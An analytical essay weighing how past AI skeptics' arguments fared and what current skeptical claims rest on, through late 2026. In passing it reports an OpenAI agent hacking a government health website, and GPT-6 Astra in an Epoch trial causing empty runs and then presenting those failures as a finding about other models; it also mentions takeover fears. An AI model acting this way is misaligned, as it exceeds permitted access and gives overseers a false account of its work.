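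Pinker also argued that people use language to express and recognize intentions, whereas GPT-3 only extended text. He thought that fixing this would take deep thought about how to represent intentions. ChatGPT came out about five months later, and people were soon using it for all three jobs. The software researcher Martin Monperrus now lists legal briefs, code and scientific papers among the things language models write. Pinker may have been right about what GPT-3 lacked, but OpenAI made a lot of progress without a theory of intentions, by using people's ratings and adding a chat window.

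People can ignore a product because it is expensive, awkward or unreliable, and companies can fix some of those problems in months. The fact that nobody uses a product now is therefore a good guide to future use only if the cause is hard to remove. Unreliability did persist for a while. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

### "Only statistics"

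With the phrase "correlations between words, and nothing more," Marcus and Davis treat a description of GPT-3's machinery as a limit on what it can do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this the Redescription Fallacy. A piano can likewise be described as hammers striking strings, yet it produces harmony. The argument becomes valid only with evidence that a system fitting the description cannot have the ability in question.

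Marcus did have such evidence about his 1997 copying networks, which had no way to apply what they learned about the other digits to the last one. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) makes a similar argument about language models. Suppose several paths lead away from a starting point and a network must write out the one that reaches a given goal. In ordinary training, the network predicts each step after seeing the correct earlier steps. Every step after the first is then easy, because the path doesn't fork again. The network learns to follow the path but never learns to choose the right one at the start, which requires looking ahead.

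The paper attributes the failure to this way of training, not to the transformer, which can learn the task when trained differently. So some limits are real, but the description "it only predicts the next word" is too coarse to identify them.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish what a system knows, its competence, from what it does on a given occasion, its performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that people comparing humans with machines had neglected this distinction. Babies, for example, expect things to fall. In experiments, they stare longer at an object floating in midair than at one resting on a surface. They drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity.

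The distinction can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to talk, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, so the vocal tract was not the whole explanation.

Firestone proposed three ways to make such comparisons fair:

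- **Give the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a network misclassify it, and researchers had called this evidence of "an astonishing difference" in how the two process information. But the human eye blurs such details before the brain can use them. When researchers put a model of the retina in front of the networks, the changes needed to turn a "cat" into a "dog" made the picture look more like a dog to people too.
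- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some networks label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle." They have to pick a label from a fixed list, and people given a similar choice tend to agree with them.
- **Fit the task to each.** People can recognize an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, and then they suddenly fail. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but they were seeing patches chosen for people. With patches chosen for networks, they failed just as suddenly.

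Firestone cited same-or-different judgments as a failure that fair testing could not explain away, but Gupta and colleagues later solved that task. Fair testing can show that a trained network lacks an ability, but it can't rule out that another way of training would supply it.

A language model can also fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways to test whether a model distinguishes the grammatical "every child has studied" from "every child have studied": asking it which sentence is better, or checking which one it assigns a higher probability. Models often do better on the second test, because answering questions about grammar is a separate skill. The paper also discusses a study in which people beat models on sentences with several nested clauses. The people had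 received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had not. When the prompt included a few examples, models did at least as well as people.

In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* (2022), Hofstadter judged GPT-3 clueless because it gave straight answers to absurd questions. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* reported that GPT-3 could often spot such questions if the prompt told it to answer nonsense with "yo be real." Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. That is the right kind of doubt, and one can test it by asking questions that are unusual but sensible.

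People make a similar mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two," although the ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this that they don't know the story. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) cites this mistake as a reason not to infer too much from isolated failures by language models. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that critics often compare machines with an inflated idea of what people can do.

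A bad answer is good evidence of a missing ability when the failure persists despite rewording, a few examples and room to work, as Nim's did. Blaming the prompt has limits, because if every failure were the prompt's fault, no result could show that a model lacks an ability.

### Hofstadter on chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter guessed that no chess program would ever beat everyone. He thought other programs might one day do it, but they would be generally intelligent, and might say they were bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He thought playing so well required the ability to step outside a task and look at it as a whole, and that a machine with that ability could not be confined to chess.

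IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves. In 1996, after Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov, Hofstadter had told a reporter that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. In 2014 he said he had been "dead wrong."

People probably need something like general intelligence to play great chess, but it doesn't follow that a machine does, because there may be another way to play. To justify that inference, Hofstadter would have had to show that no other method could work, by analyzing chess rather than chess players. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap in reasoning in vision research. Feedback connections may be enough for a visual reasoning task without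 being necessary for it.

AI enthusiasts had shared Hofstadter's premise. According to a history quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, early AI researchers believed that whoever mastered chess would have reached the core of human intellect. They hoped work on chess would lead to general intelligence, while Hofstadter thought a program could not master chess without it. Deep Blue showed that both were wrong by mastering chess without general intelligence.

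Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, after the 1996 match, that events had thoroughly disproved Hofstadter's prediction about chess, but that Hofstadter was "profoundly right" in a deeper sense. He noted that Deep Blue could not determine whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one, while Kasparov had worked out the program's weakness and won the match. Kasparov lost the rematch a year later. Davis had allowed for that possibility, and maintained that a reasoner who can abstract is far more adaptable than one who can't. That may well be true, but it is a different claim from the prediction about chess.

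### Slow progress and fast computers

In May 2018 Piekniewski (2018), in *AI winter is well on its way*, argued that deep learning scaled badly. The version in VentureBeat's *The AI winter is well on its way* notes that AlexNet, the image network of 2012, had about 60 million weights, and asks whether models with a thousand times as many were a thousand times as capable, or even a hundred. They weren't. But the speed of progress depends on two things:

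progress per year = progress per doubling of computation × doublings per year.

When progress depended on better chips, computation doubled roughly every two years, or five times in a decade. OpenAI reported that same month that the computation used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every 3.4 months since 2012, which is five times in 17 months. Even if each doubling brought only a small gain, the gain per year could be large. Rising costs later slowed the growth in computation, but it stayed much faster than the improvement in chips.

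Extrapolating from past progress, whether slow or fast, is sound when whatever drove that progress will keep growing at the same rate. Brooks gave the example of the iPod. The memory in a model priced at about $400 doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Continuing that trend would have given 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone had 256, because buyers could already carry all their music. Brooks also called the success of deep learning "an isolated event," with no law for predicting when the next one would come. He was right that nobody had such a law in 2017, but OpenAI measured something close to one for language models less than three years later.

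### Hype as evidence

Skeptics often had good reason to think that enthusiasts were exaggerating. Some then concluded that little would come of the technology, which doesn't follow. If enthusiasts exaggerate both about technologies that work and about those that don't, their exaggeration is no evidence of whether a technology will work.

Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) doubted that driverless cars would arrive in 2018, 2019 and 2021, as Elon Musk, General Motors and Ford had respectively promised. It also reported Piekniewski's view that deep learning had slowed. The doubt about cars was right, but deep learning had not slowed. The broken promises about cars were not evidence of what neural networks would do with text.

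The economist Bryan Caplan made the argument from hype in *AI Bet!* in January 2023, writing that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. ChatGPT had just scored 31 out of 100 on his midterm exam, a D. According to Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Caplan said this strengthened his suspicion that enthusiasts pick out the best results. In March GPT-4 scored 73, an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me," and admitted that he would have expected a C that year and a B in three years.

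A base rate is a good starting point when the only evidence is a promoter's word, but Caplan also had an AI's D in economics. That grade was a sign of rapid progress because, as Barnett pointed out, getting computers to comprehend even basic sentences had long seemed extremely hard.

### The same steps in claims that held up

If these steps explained the failures by themselves, they should be missing from the skeptics' successes. They aren't.

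| Step | Where it misled | Where it gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| This system fails, so the method will | GPT-2's sums | Bigger language models alone did not solve ARC |
| It is only statistics, so it can't follow | GPT-3 | BERT on arguments |
| It answered badly, so it lacks the ability | GPT-3 on absurd questions | BERT on the lawyer and the judge |
| People need this faculty, so a machine will | Chess | Driverless taxis, which still call on human judgment in odd situations |
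| Progress was slow, so it will be slow | The AI winter forecast in 2018 | Household robots |
| Enthusiasts exaggerate, so little will come | Caplan's midterm | Driverless cars by 2021 |

Some of the claims that held up had extra evidence behind them. Niven and Kao identified the words BERT was relying on, rather than just calling it statistical. Brooks's claim about household robots drew on decades of experience of how long it takes to get a machine from a laboratory into a home.

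### What the successful skeptics relied on

In a 2017 essay, Brooks wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, and he took this as a sign of how far machines were from improving themselves. Language models overturned the claim about code within a few years, but his claims about how slowly machines spread have held up much better.

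Brooks's reasons were mostly about cost and equipment. A web company can release new software every hour and withdraw it if something breaks, but a car bought in 2017 may still be on the road in 2040. Factories still ran on a type of controller introduced in 1968, and Tesla was hiring technicians to work on these controllers. A German team's van had driven itself for 20 kilometers on a public freeway in 1987, and thirty years later nobody had a driverless service. Brooks also mocked a forecast that robots would cut the number of American grounds and maintenance workers from a million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. He found no robots doing those jobs and no realistic demonstrations of robots that could.

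Reliability was another good reason for doubt. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* points out that products meet endless unusual cases that their designers did not foresee, so a successful prototype is often five or ten years from the mass market. Many machine learning researchers had little experience of this because they worked on advertisements and recommendations, where a mistake does little harm. A self-driving car that meets ten unusual situations a day and handles 99% of them correctly will still get one wrong every ten days on average, whereas a film recommender can be a viable product with a far higher error rate.

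Brooks had noticed that search engines can get by with imperfect answers because they show several and let the user choose. Chatbots benefit in the same way when someone reads a draft before sending it, but a robot lifting a patient out of bed has to get it right the first time.

Physical tasks are also short of training data. Language models could learn from the huge amount of writing on the web, but nobody had a comparable record of what hands feel and do. This probably explains part of the difference, but some doubts about physical machines were also wrong, such as Brooks's forecast about driverless taxis that let riders choose their stops.

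### Hindsight, bad quotations and vague claims

These errors are easier to see in hindsight. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were, and later asked them to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had. Davis allows for this bias in his review when he says that, if hindsight isn't deceiving him, the chess prediction seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979.

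Hindsight also affects which arguments look like errors. If language models had stopped improving in 2020, this list would include enthusiasts who extended a straight line on a graph, and the iPod would be the obvious comparison. It is fairer to judge an argument by the support it had when it was made. Hofstadter's chess forecast was already weak by that standard in 1979, though he did call it speculation. Doubting in 2019 that bigger networks would learn to reason was not foolish, since even Branwen had not found the argument for scale convincing before GPT-3.

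Selective quotation can also distort what people claimed. Muehlhauser traced well-known AI forecasts to their sources and found that some were less extravagant than their reputation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs involving rough terrain or face-to-face service. Skeptics' remarks also lose their context, as Pearl's remark about "curve fitting" did.

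Famous people may also be a poor sample of informed opinion. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts over about two decades and found that those the media consulted most tended to be less accurate. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. Nobody has run a similar study of AI forecasters of the 2010s.

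Tetlock also found that experts whose forecasts failed often said they had been nearly right, or wrong only about the timing. Marcus's "Pending/Still true" and Hinton's defense of his forecast about radiologists both fit this pattern. They could still turn out to be right, but no one can show that a forecast is wrong if the forecaster can always extend the deadline.

Caplan's remedy is to bet on specific terms. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he summarizes a disagreement about how much AI will change the economy, calls his summary "vague poetry," and replaces it with written terms that include the size of the world economy by the end of 2044. Few people in the 2010s were that specific, so those who made clear claims look worse when the claims are scored. In 1978 the AI pioneer John McCarthy said that domestic robots were "anywhere from five to 500 years away," which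 nobody can prove too optimistic until 2478. Hofstadter's forecast about chess looks much worse, partly because it was specific enough to be proved wrong.

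## What the record implies for skeptical arguments in 2026

By late 2026, few skeptics were saying that language models couldn't add or follow an argument. They argued instead about what "understanding" requires, what test scores measure, whether text can prepare a machine for the physical world, and whether AI is reliable enough to pay for itself. Some of these arguments repeat inferences that failed before, but others rest on evidence that skeptics lacked in 2018.

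### Arguments about words

In September 2026 the magazine Undark asked five experts whether AI could ever match human intelligence. *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?* (Downes, 2026) reports that most of them considered machine and human intelligence fundamentally different. For Emily Bender, one difference is that people attach meaning to words. Downes complains that the experts never explain how people do that, and suspects that the experts don't know.

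Bender's point repeats the in-principle claim of 2020, and no test score is evidence for or against it. Downes's complaint doesn't refute it either, but it exposes a gap in the argument. Without an account of how people attach meaning to words, it is hard to show that a model lacks whatever lets them do so.

Bender (2026) also objects to the name of the field, writing in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "does not refer to a coherent set of technologies and it never has." It began as a label for a grant proposal in 1955, and it now covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate, transcribe speech, match faces and write text. She thinks grouping them together is part of the sales pitch, because it suggests that one technology can do everything. This criticism was stronger in 2018, when each of those jobs needed its own system. A single chatbot can now translate, transcribe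 and write, though predicting a protein's shape still usually takes a specialized program.

*How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) recommends describing systems by what people build or use them to do. Norman Lewis takes up the idea in *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (spiked, 2026), which discusses a news report that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government health website. Instead of an agent's "goals", he would speak of "success conditions" that engineers specify. He also argues that an agent acting on human instructions can't be breaking free of human control.

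The new vocabulary is harmless, but that conclusion doesn't follow from it. An agent can carry out an instruction in a way that nobody asked for or would have approved, whatever we call its target. Lewis describes the machinery and infers from that description a limit on what it can do, as Marcus and Davis did with GPT-3.

Lewis also points out that the 1955 proposal spoke of machines that *simulate* intelligence, and that simulating a capacity is not the same as having it. This is true of many things, just as a simulated storm produces no rain. But a simulated proof that passes a proof checker is a proof, so the distinction matters more for consciousness than for mathematics.

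In November 2026, the pseudonymous neuroscience blogger Neuroskeptic drew a more useful distinction, between explanations that make a thing less impressive and explanations that don't (*AI and Human Self-Understanding*, 2026). ELIZA's conversation looks trivial once you know that it repeated what people typed with small changes. Neuroskeptic thinks that looking inside modern models has had the opposite effect, because researchers found as much complexity there as the behavior suggested. The discovery of features inside Claude that represent planned rhymes fits this view, though researchers have also found simple shortcuts.

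### What a score measures

Melanie Mitchell's current argument is harder to fault because she is not predicting that models will fail. She told Quanta Magazine in August 2026 that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition, and proposed six principles for doing better. According to Quanta's introduction, whether a model reasons or only writes text that looks like reasoning affects how far people can trust it and how closely they need to supervise it.

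This is a claim about tests, so it applies to failures as well as successes. It is also more cautious than Mitchell's 2018 claim that bigger networks alone were unlikely to cross the barrier of meaning. She has some evidence, including the models that could solve an ARC puzzle but not use its rule in other ways. *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026) mentions an AI test that Riley and Mitchell both used to like and now have mixed feelings about.

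A 2025 dispute shows how much a conclusion can depend on the test. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of gradually increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

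Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time and the ten-disk puzzle almost never. Giving the models the algorithm did not help. The models wrote less reasoning as they approached the puzzle size at which they failed, although they had room for more. Marcus asked in a headline whether this was "a knockout blow for LLMs."

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Claude as a co-author. He had three objections:

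- The largest Hanoi puzzles needed more text than the models were allowed to write.
- Another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river in a boat for three, has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Apple counted every attempt at these sizes as a failure.
- When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they wrote one correctly.

"The Illusion of Thinking" (2025) reported that reasoning models failed on larger versions of puzzles such as Tower of Hanoi and river crossing. A rebuttal, "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", objected that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and it was right. Its other objection, that the models ran into a limit on output length, explains less. Ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens at roughly ten tokens a move, and the models could write 64,000. The rebuttal also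 reported that models could write a program to solve Tower of Hanoi, which shows that they knew the method but couldn't carry it out move by move.

Small slips may explain much of that gap, because they add up over many steps. A model that makes the right move 99.9% of the time gets through 1,023 moves without an error only about 36% of the time, and at 99% per move it would almost never do so. Apple's better evidence came from the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Claude usually went wrong within the first few moves, so the length of the puzzle can't explain its failures.

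Later in 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They gave a small language model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among several answers. So language models can do very long tasks if other software divides the work into steps and selects the answers. This supports Marcus's milder claim that networks need symbolic tools around them, but not the word "illusion" in the title of Apple's paper, because a failure under particular conditions doesn't show that an ability is absent.

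### Text and the physical world

Yann LeCun makes the boldest current claim about AI's limits. He left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that the next breakthrough would come from systems that can understand and predict the physical world, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of a Korea Herald report. He said that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, and that language, unlike the real world, had turned out to be easy for machines. He thinks predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, while most of what happens in the world is not.

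LeCun is right about what machines can't yet do, and he has better evidence than the skeptics who doubted language models in 2018. Companies have spent many years and a lot of money on driverless cars and household robots, and both are late. But to conclude from this that the method is a dead end, one needs a reason to think that the cause of the delay will persist. Bender and Koller went wrong by drawing the same kind of conclusion from GPT-2's sums.

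His reason is that the physical world is less predictable than text, which may be right but is partly hindsight. Researchers surveyed in 2016 did not expect AI to match the best Putnam contestants until 2050, so they evidently did not see mathematics as a domain of easily predicted sequences. The comparison with a teenager also favors the human, since anyone taking a first driving lesson has already spent sixteen years watching things move.

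It is unclear what result would count against LeCun's view. Suppose a company trains a language model further on video and robot data, and the resulting robot can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. LeCun could say that the robot works because it has a world model, and his opponents could say that a language model learned to do the task. They would have to agree beforehand on whether to call such a system a language model.

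In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Rodney Brooks looks ahead to January 1, 2036. He expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond then, though "pathetic" is much harder to score than the descriptions on his 2018 list. He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to work close to people unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical systems. For driverless cars, he suggests watching how often people have to intervene, because that will determine whether the business is profitable. Tracking interventions is better than arguing over whether a taxi with remote helpers is driverless.

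Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation later than many of his colleagues do, with a median date of 2040. But Erdil also expects that by 2027 AI will be able to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If it can, LeCun and Brooks could still be right about household robots, since a laundry-folding robot needn't cope with stairs or children, but they would have less reason to treat physical skill as a distant problem.

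### Are language models bound to be unreliable?

In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) says he warned that language models would be unreliable, and that studies finding little return on companies' AI spending seem to support his warning. He acknowledges that models may be improving, but doubts they will improve fast enough to justify the investment.

Recent measurements support part of this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model that fails to answer a factual question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

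Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. At a rate of 59%, the first will give about 24 wrong answers to the other 40. At 4%, the second will give one or two. Anyone relying on the first model has good reason to complain. But all four are language models, so bluffing this often can't be an unavoidable result of learning to predict text. The figures support a claim about particular models and count against the same claim about the method. (A low rate isn't everything, since a model that refused every question would score 0%.)

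### Trials on real work

Skeptics have stronger evidence from Epoch AI, a research group that tested models on its own employees' jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe giving models tasks such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and grading the work by the standards they apply to staff. In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average.

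That doesn't mean they were two thirds of the way to replacing anyone. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces if an employee had submitted it, and the models may have met mainly the easier standards. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

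Three weeks later, Epoch reported results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. This is very direct support for Mitchell, because the index did not reflect a 17-point difference in the quality of real work. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

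"None on any task" makes the models look worse than they are. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch had already dropped chart-making from the trial and begun to automate it. If a trial drops each task once models have mastered it, only the tasks they fail will remain.

The Remote Labor Index scores freelance work in the same way, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether an agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later passed on 15.8%, an increase from 6 to about 38 of the 240 projects. Some of the gain came from better software around the models. The top success rate rose sixfold, but the best agent still failed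 five projects out of six, so both enthusiasts and Marcus can fairly cite these results.

### Judging last year's models

In November 2026 a reader replied to Hong and colleagues that the best agent on the Remote Labor Index had scored only 2.5%, but that figure was a year old. Bowman had complained in 2021 about people citing outdated results, and the problem is worse when companies replace their best models every few months. Apple's paper reports results for models that their makers have long since replaced, and even Epoch's October results were out of date within three weeks.

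The complaint that skeptics cite outdated models is a good reason to distrust old failures as a guide to current ones. But many people use free or older models, and the old results may still apply to those. Enthusiasts can also excuse any failure by saying the next model will fix it, which makes their claim as hard to refute as the vaguest skeptical one. Running the same test on several generations of models, as the Center for AI Safety has done, answers the complaint and gives both sides a trend to debate.

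Trends can also mislead, because a curve that fits past data well may predict even the next few months poorly. When Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that AI progress might soon level off, their single S-curve fit the past data much better than METR's exponential curve did. Its average squared error was 27, against 340, though they cautioned that the two fits were not directly comparable. Using a two-part model, they estimated that growth in reasoning ability would begin to slow in June 2026. But METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, twice as fast as before.

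### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI may become much more capable, but they argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that its effects on the economy will take decades because organizations have to change how they work. Their main precedent is electricity in factories. Owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for one big electric motor. The large gains came only after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey from August 2024 in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but people used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

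This argument is closer to Brooks's successful forecasts, which were about cost, habit and what happens when something goes wrong. It doesn't rely on any of the inferences skeptics drew when they got language models wrong.

Hong and colleagues have a different explanation for the slow effects. On their account, a model that meets 65% of a standard saves little work because someone has to find and fix the rest, but once it reaches 100%, people will hand the task over. Epoch handed over its basic charts almost at once. After a model can do a job properly, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect years of reorganization, while Hong and colleagues would expect fast adoption.

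AI companies have adopted their own tools very quickly. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites OpenAI figures showing that the tenth of its researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer of 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February. These companies can adopt AI more easily than most, since they built the tools and have no patients or passengers to protect. Hospitals will probably adopt it more slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

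### Is a financial bubble evidence about AI?

Marcus's most recent arguments are mostly about money. Since August 2023 he has warned that generative AI might prove a financial dud, because companies using similar methods and data would end up in a price war. Three years later, he says, prices are lower, competition is fiercer and profits are still hard to come by. He went further on November 16, writing in *Game over, man?* (Marcus, 2026) that it "sure looks like the bubble has finally popped." Oracle's shares had fallen about 61% since he described the excitement over its deal with OpenAI as "peak bubble."

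Marcus's forecast of competition has held up well. His announcement that the bubble had burst was hasty. One of his two main reasons was that the chipmaker Nvidia would stop financing the industry after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, but Huang was back within a week, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (November 2026). Marcus had also written that nobody would be surprised if AI-written code had caused a big Microsoft outage. Microsoft said AI was not the cause, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026).

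Even if Marcus is right about the bubble, that would be weak evidence about what the models can do. Investors in internet companies lost fortunes in 2000, but the internet kept growing. A price war can even be a sign that several companies have built something that works. Share prices are therefore a poor guide to whether models understand anything, though Marcus's argument is still a reason for shareholders to worry, however good the models are.

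### Do past errors predict future ones?

Narayanan and Kapoor had taken up this question earlier, in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* They conceded that deep learning researchers had often proved skeptics wrong, and thought this history was why researchers tended to dismiss any new doubt as the view of outsiders who would soon be corrected. But the old obstacles were technical, such as too little data and computing power, and many of the new ones were social. More computing power won't reveal which job applicant will do well or which defendant will commit a crime, and complicated methods hardly beat simple statistical formulas at such predictions.

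This is a sound reason not to judge claims about one subject by the record on another, but only if the subjects differ, and Narayanan and Kapoor drew one of the boundaries badly. They wrote that the case for general methods over expert knowledge broke down quickly outside chess, Go and narrow tasks in vision and language, but language models soon went far beyond narrow tasks. Their boundary around predicting people's futures looks firmer, because much of what decides those futures hasn't happened yet and isn't in anyone's data.

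Patel now argues for expecting much more from AI. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics did a lot to change his mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and about a month before he wrote, an AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

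The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that models solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He thinks AI research needs it less than mathematics does, because an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes a model better, which it can measure. Another critic, Cindy Wu, answers that choosing a measure that models can't game is most of the work. Patel proposes several measures in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

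He also concedes a good deal to the skeptics. He says models are "currently worse than humans at almost everything" and that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. His forecast depends on narrow progress in AI research turning into progress everywhere else. That happened with the transformer, which researchers invented for translation and which turned out to be useful for nearly everything, but expecting it to happen again is an extrapolation.

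Others also changed their minds, as Patel did. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people bringing their forecasts forward after METR reported that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. One of them, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. Reversals like Patel's deserve some weight, because people rarely enjoy announcing them. But if ten people revise their forecasts in the same direction after reading the same report, their revisions should count as much closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

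### How far a record should move a reader

Suppose a skeptic says that AI won't do some job by 2030, and a reader has no opinion on it. The reader thinks the skeptic is either a good judge, whose claims are right 70% of the time, or a poor one, whose claims are right 30% of the time. If the reader considers these equally likely, the reader would give the new claim a 50% chance of being right.

Now the reader picks five of the skeptic's old claims at random and finds that four were wrong. The rule for updating is

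new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one possibility than under the other. Here it is

(0.7⁴ × 0.3) / (0.3⁴ × 0.7) ≈ 12.7

in favor of "poor judge." The odds go from 1:1 to 12.7:1, which is a 93% chance that the skeptic is a poor judge. The chance that the new claim is right falls to

0.07 × 0.7 + 0.93 × 0.3 ≈ 0.33.

So even a dreadful record takes the claim only from 50% to 33%.

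Suppose instead that an opponent chose the five claims, after reading 20 of the skeptic's old claims and publishing four misses and one hit. If the skeptic were a good judge, about six of the 20 claims would be misses, and the opponent could find at least four 89% of the time. If the skeptic were a poor judge, the opponent could practically always find four. The likelihood ratio is now only 1 / 0.89, or about 1.12.

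| How the five claims were chosen | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a poor judge | Chance the new claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 12.7 | 93% | 33% |
| Picked for misses from 20 claims | 1.12 | 53% | 49% |

The same four mistakes are strong evidence in the first case and almost no evidence in the second. Most lists of embarrassing quotations about AI are like the second case.

Enthusiasts have lists like this too. Roberto Pieraccini worked on speech recognition in the 1990s, when he and his colleagues kept saying that natural conversation with machines was a few years away. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls a list of Bill Gates's public predictions that speech recognition would become mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 or 2015. Gates was repeating one belief, so multiplying six likelihood ratios would exaggerate how bad a forecaster he was.

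The ratio should also shrink when the new claim is about a different subject. If the skeptic's four misses were about language and the new claim is about robots, the reader might use a ratio of 2 instead of 12.7, and the claim would still have a 43% chance of being true. Direct evidence can easily outweigh the skeptic's record. If a good trial gives a result that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the claim that had fallen to 33% rises to 83%. Running a trial like Epoch's is therefore usually more informative than spending the same time on old quotations.

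### Questions for a new claim

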